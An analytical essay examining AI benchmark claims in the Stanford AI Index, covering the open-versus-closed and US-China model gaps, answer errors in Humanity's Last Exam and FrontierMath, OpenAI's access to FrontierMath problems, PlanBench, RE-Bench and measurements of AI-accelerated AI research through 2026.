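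Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, give some support to DeepSeek's account of its hardware. Epoch estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, took about eight times as many. This could mean that chip shortages pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, or that access to chips matters less than supporters of the controls hoped. Arena scores can't show which explanation is right.

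Some readers have taken the Index's percentages too literally. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation, cites the fall from 9.3% to 1.7% as evidence of China's progress and bases China's AI efficiency on its relative performance gap with the US. An economic model that used the Arena percentages this way would give a different answer if Arena changed the zero point of its scores.

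In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) use a broader index and find a less dramatic result. They give the US 12.9 out of 15 points for technical performance and China 9.98, partly because US institutions produced 40 notable models in 2024 and Chinese institutions produced 15. These scores reflect how many important models each country produces more than how good its best one is.

Stanford HAI also says that the convergence confirms predictions from 2023 that AI companies have no technological "moat," or lasting technical advantage that protects them from rivals. This goes further than the evidence. Similar Arena scores show that rivals can build chatbots that users like about equally, but companies can have other advantages. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that the pressure falls mainly on the models, and that companies can still protect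 themselves through distribution, proprietary data and customer relationships, though it warns that these advantages may not last. One developer it cites said an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) treats the US lead in frontier closed models as a temporary window.

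### Measuring the gap in months

Another way to measure the gap is by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. This avoids having to judge how much a one-point difference in score matters. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task (cited in *Beyond the Binary*, 2026). In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of three months on its index of overall capability, and in May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

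The lag looks longer on some other tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Contamination could explain the difference, or developers could be tuning their models to well-known tests. The analysis finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so the chapter's February 2025 figures come from a time when open-weight models were unusually close to closed ones.

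In October 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to its *Open-weight models* page. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot planned to release the weights on November 4.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. It scored ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese column, reported that the firm expected the release of the weights to cut the gap between open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3. But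 closed models soon improved, and by December 4 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best of them, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

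## Hard exams and timed trials: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and RE-Bench

As models neared the maximum score on tests like MMLU, researchers built harder ones. Stanford HAI's sixth highlight lists three on which AI still did badly in early 2025. The top scores were 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, 2% on FrontierMath and 35.5% on BigCodeBench, a programming test with a human standard of 97%. The highlight omits that the BigCodeBench figure is for a hard subset. On the full set, the best models scored 56.1%.

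### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI set out to write an exam at the limits of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) explains that subject experts submitted questions with short, checkable answers. The organizers first gave each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer, and human reviewers chose from these.

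Because of this filter, the first scores had to be low, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that they were low "partially by design." OpenAI's o1 could still get some questions right that models had missed during the filtering, because a model's answers vary between attempts. But the organizers kept these questions because models had failed them, so o1's score of 8.8% is weak evidence of how it would do on expert-level questions in general. It scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, which experts also wrote.

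The exam also changed after the Index team collected its data, when it had 2,700 questions. According to a wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the organizers then asked the public to report faulty questions and questions whose answers could be found by searching. They settled on a final set of 2,500 on April 3, 2025, four days before the Index came out. On the final set, o1 scored 8.0%.

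### Wrong answers in the exam

Rejecting every question that models get right also raises the share of questions with a wrong official answer. Suppose experts send in 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 76 of the 95 sound questions and leaves 19. It removes none of the faulty ones, because a model that works out the correct answer doesn't match the official one. Five of the remaining 24 questions, or 21%, are faulty.

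Later checks found error rates of roughly this size. FutureHouse, a nonprofit lab that builds AI agents for science, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

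*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 multi-step physics questions. In 16, the official answer was wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

*HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised edition of the exam, confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions as correct and repaired another 1,143, leaving 689 neither confirmed nor repaired. Not every repair involved a wrong answer, since the review also covered ambiguous wording and faulty explanations. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised edition.

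In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the 65-point rise over o1 comes from tools, which Claude could use and o1 could not. Scores on the original exam may also have little room left to rise. If between 16% and 29% of all official answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 71% to 84%. The organizers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

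Phan and colleagues had speculated that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025. Given the November 2026 score, models passed that mark either on time or less than a year late.

### FrontierMath and the missing o3

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished math problems that Epoch AI had mathematicians write and vet. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number or a formula, so a computer can grade it. In the current version, a model can reason and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. This makes grading quick and objective, but a model gets full credit for a right answer even if no mathematician would accept its reasoning as a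 proof.

The 2% in the highlight was the best score among the six models Epoch tested when it launched FrontierMath. Stanford HAI's chart also shows OpenAI's o3 at 25.2%, a score the highlight omits. Yet the gains in the first highlight, 48.9 points on GPQA and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, are based on o3's scores.

Including o3 in both highlights would have raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 25.2%, while excluding it from both would have cut the gains on GPQA and SWE-bench to 38.5 and 60.2 points. OpenAI supplied o3's scores on all three benchmarks, so Epoch's own measurement of the 2% is a weak reason to leave o3 out of only the FrontierMath highlight.

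### OpenAI's access to the problems

Readers had good reason to be careful with the 25.2%, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions. The exception was a planned set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get only the questions.

Epoch couldn't reveal OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch announced the partnership around the time of o3's launch in December 2024, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement. A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says most people had the impression that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

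OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems or, less blatantly, used them to choose between versions of the model. There is no evidence that it did either. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But according to The Decoder, he said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on a set of problems with withheld solutions. The forum user bruce, citing Glazer, pointed out that this set did not exist yet. The same post cites Glazer as saying that some FrontierMath problems were only as hard as those at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A score of 25% therefore did not necessarily mean that o3 could do research-level mathematics.

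Stanford HAI's passage on FrontierMath doesn't mention OpenAI's funding, although Epoch had announced the partnership months earlier.

On April 18, 2025, eleven days after the Index came out, Epoch published its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's 25.2% came from a prerelease version with aggressive test-time compute settings, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had also adjusted the released model to make it cheaper and more useful in general. The 10% is a better guide to what users were getting, though it doesn't prove that the 25.2% was false. Even 10% is five times the figure in the highlight.

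A later set of extra-hard problems, Tier 4, allows a rough check on whether access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the withheld ones. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the other 28. The numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but these results show no sign that access helped.

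### Errors, corrections and near-perfect scores

Epoch AI also underestimated how many of its FrontierMath problems were faulty. It knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of them and cautiously assumed a rate of 10%, but a later audit found errors in 42%. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version with 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer problems overall. All models' scores rose, though their ranking stayed similar. Some of the difference between early and recent scores therefore comes from corrections to the test.

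On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set and 88% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name, which would be 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the tracking site LLM Reference, lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a test that Epoch ran in September 2026.

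Stanford HAI noted in 2025 that FrontierMath's creators had hoped it would remain a challenge for years. Models solved nearly all of it in less than two years.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. This removes two of the old benchmark's weaknesses, since there is no answer key that could contain mistakes or leak to a developer.

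### Planning problems

The main evidence for Stanford HAI's ninth highlight, the warning about arithmetic and planning, is PlanBench, in which a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, but only 52.8% when the researchers disguised the wording, and only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. (The Index team's chart gives Llama 3.1 405B 8% on the disguised problems, ten times the correct 0.8%.) Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on the undisguised ones. The warning was accurate for o1-preview, though Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that a limit on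 its reasoning had lowered its scores. The same group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), worked around the problem by having a separate program check o1's plans, so any plan the combined system returned was certain to be correct.

### RE-Bench: seven research tasks against the clock

The tenth highlight, on AI agents, is based on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tasks include speeding up a kernel (a small program that does calculations on a graphics chip), running an experiment on how a model's performance grows with its size, and training GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions. For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 human experts.

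The tasks use different units, such as running time or accuracy, so METR converts every result to a common scale. The starting solution given to everyone scores 0, and a strong solution by the task's designers scores 1. A result that beats the designers' solution scores above 1. The overall score is the average across the seven tasks.

The time budget is the length of each attempt multiplied by the number of attempts, and only the best attempt counts. An eight-hour budget could mean a single eight-hour attempt or 16 half-hour ones. The experts' attempts lasted eight hours each, so their score at 32 hours is the best of four separate attempts.

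Stanford HAI reports that with a two-hour budget, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

The agents' early lead makes sense because they write code and start experiments much faster than people, and they can fit several attempts into two hours. A human expert may spend much of that time reading the code and planning. The experts also had eight hours, so their two-hour scores were presumably taken a quarter of the way through. Since the scale starts at zero, a small difference can also produce a large ratio. An agent with 0.4 scores four times as high as an expert with 0.1, but both are still far from the designers' solution.

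With more time, experts can learn from failed experiments and build on what worked. The agents gained less from extra hours, perhaps because their new attempts resembled the old ones.

Beyond eight hours, though, the human score rises only because there are more attempts to choose from, so the experts' twofold lead does not measure what one person achieves in four working days. The more the attempts differ, the more this choice raises the score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt averages 0.5 and the best of four averages 0.8. If they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best of four averages only 0.56. Some of the experts' lead may therefore come from large differences between their attempts.

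### Did the agents outperform humans?

Press coverage of the Index reported that AI agents "outperformed humans," which was true on RE-Bench with a two-hour budget but not with eight hours or more. The comparison could also have gone differently if METR had given both sides the same amount of money. Stanford HAI notes that agents can deliver results on some tasks more cheaply than people, so the same money would buy the agents more attempts.

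Seven tasks are also too few for a precise ratio. Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on six tasks and 1.6 on the seventh, while the experts score 0.1 on all of them. The agent's average is 0.4, four times the experts' average, but without the seventh task it would be only twice theirs. The real agents did have at least one unusually strong area. They could write custom kernels in Triton, a programming language for graphics chips, faster than any of the human experts.

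RE-Bench provides good evidence that agents could make real progress on some research engineering tasks in 2024, and that their advantage depended on the time limit. It provides much less evidence about research as a whole, because its tasks come with a clear goal and a way to measure progress, while researchers often have to decide what is worth studying.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

By 2026, models had nearly mastered the seven tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* uses METR's published logs, which record each attempt as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 62% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are not comparable with the average scores from 2024, but they leave almost no room for stronger models to score higher. Newer tests cover more of the work of AI research. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), for example, scores models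 on the research needed to build the next model, including choosing training data and designing algorithms.

AI companies now also measure how well agents do the companies' own research. In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover tasks that OpenAI's staff chose to give to agents, so they may not represent research in general.

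METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

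Agents have done much worse when they had to carry out a whole research project. In another 2026 study, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions themselves. The original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would, according to R&D World, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand." Two papers are a small sample, and people who have worked on the same question may be hard to please. But six days is more than four times the 32 hours at which experts had pulled ahead on RE-Bench, and the extra time did not make up for the agents' poor choices about what to try.
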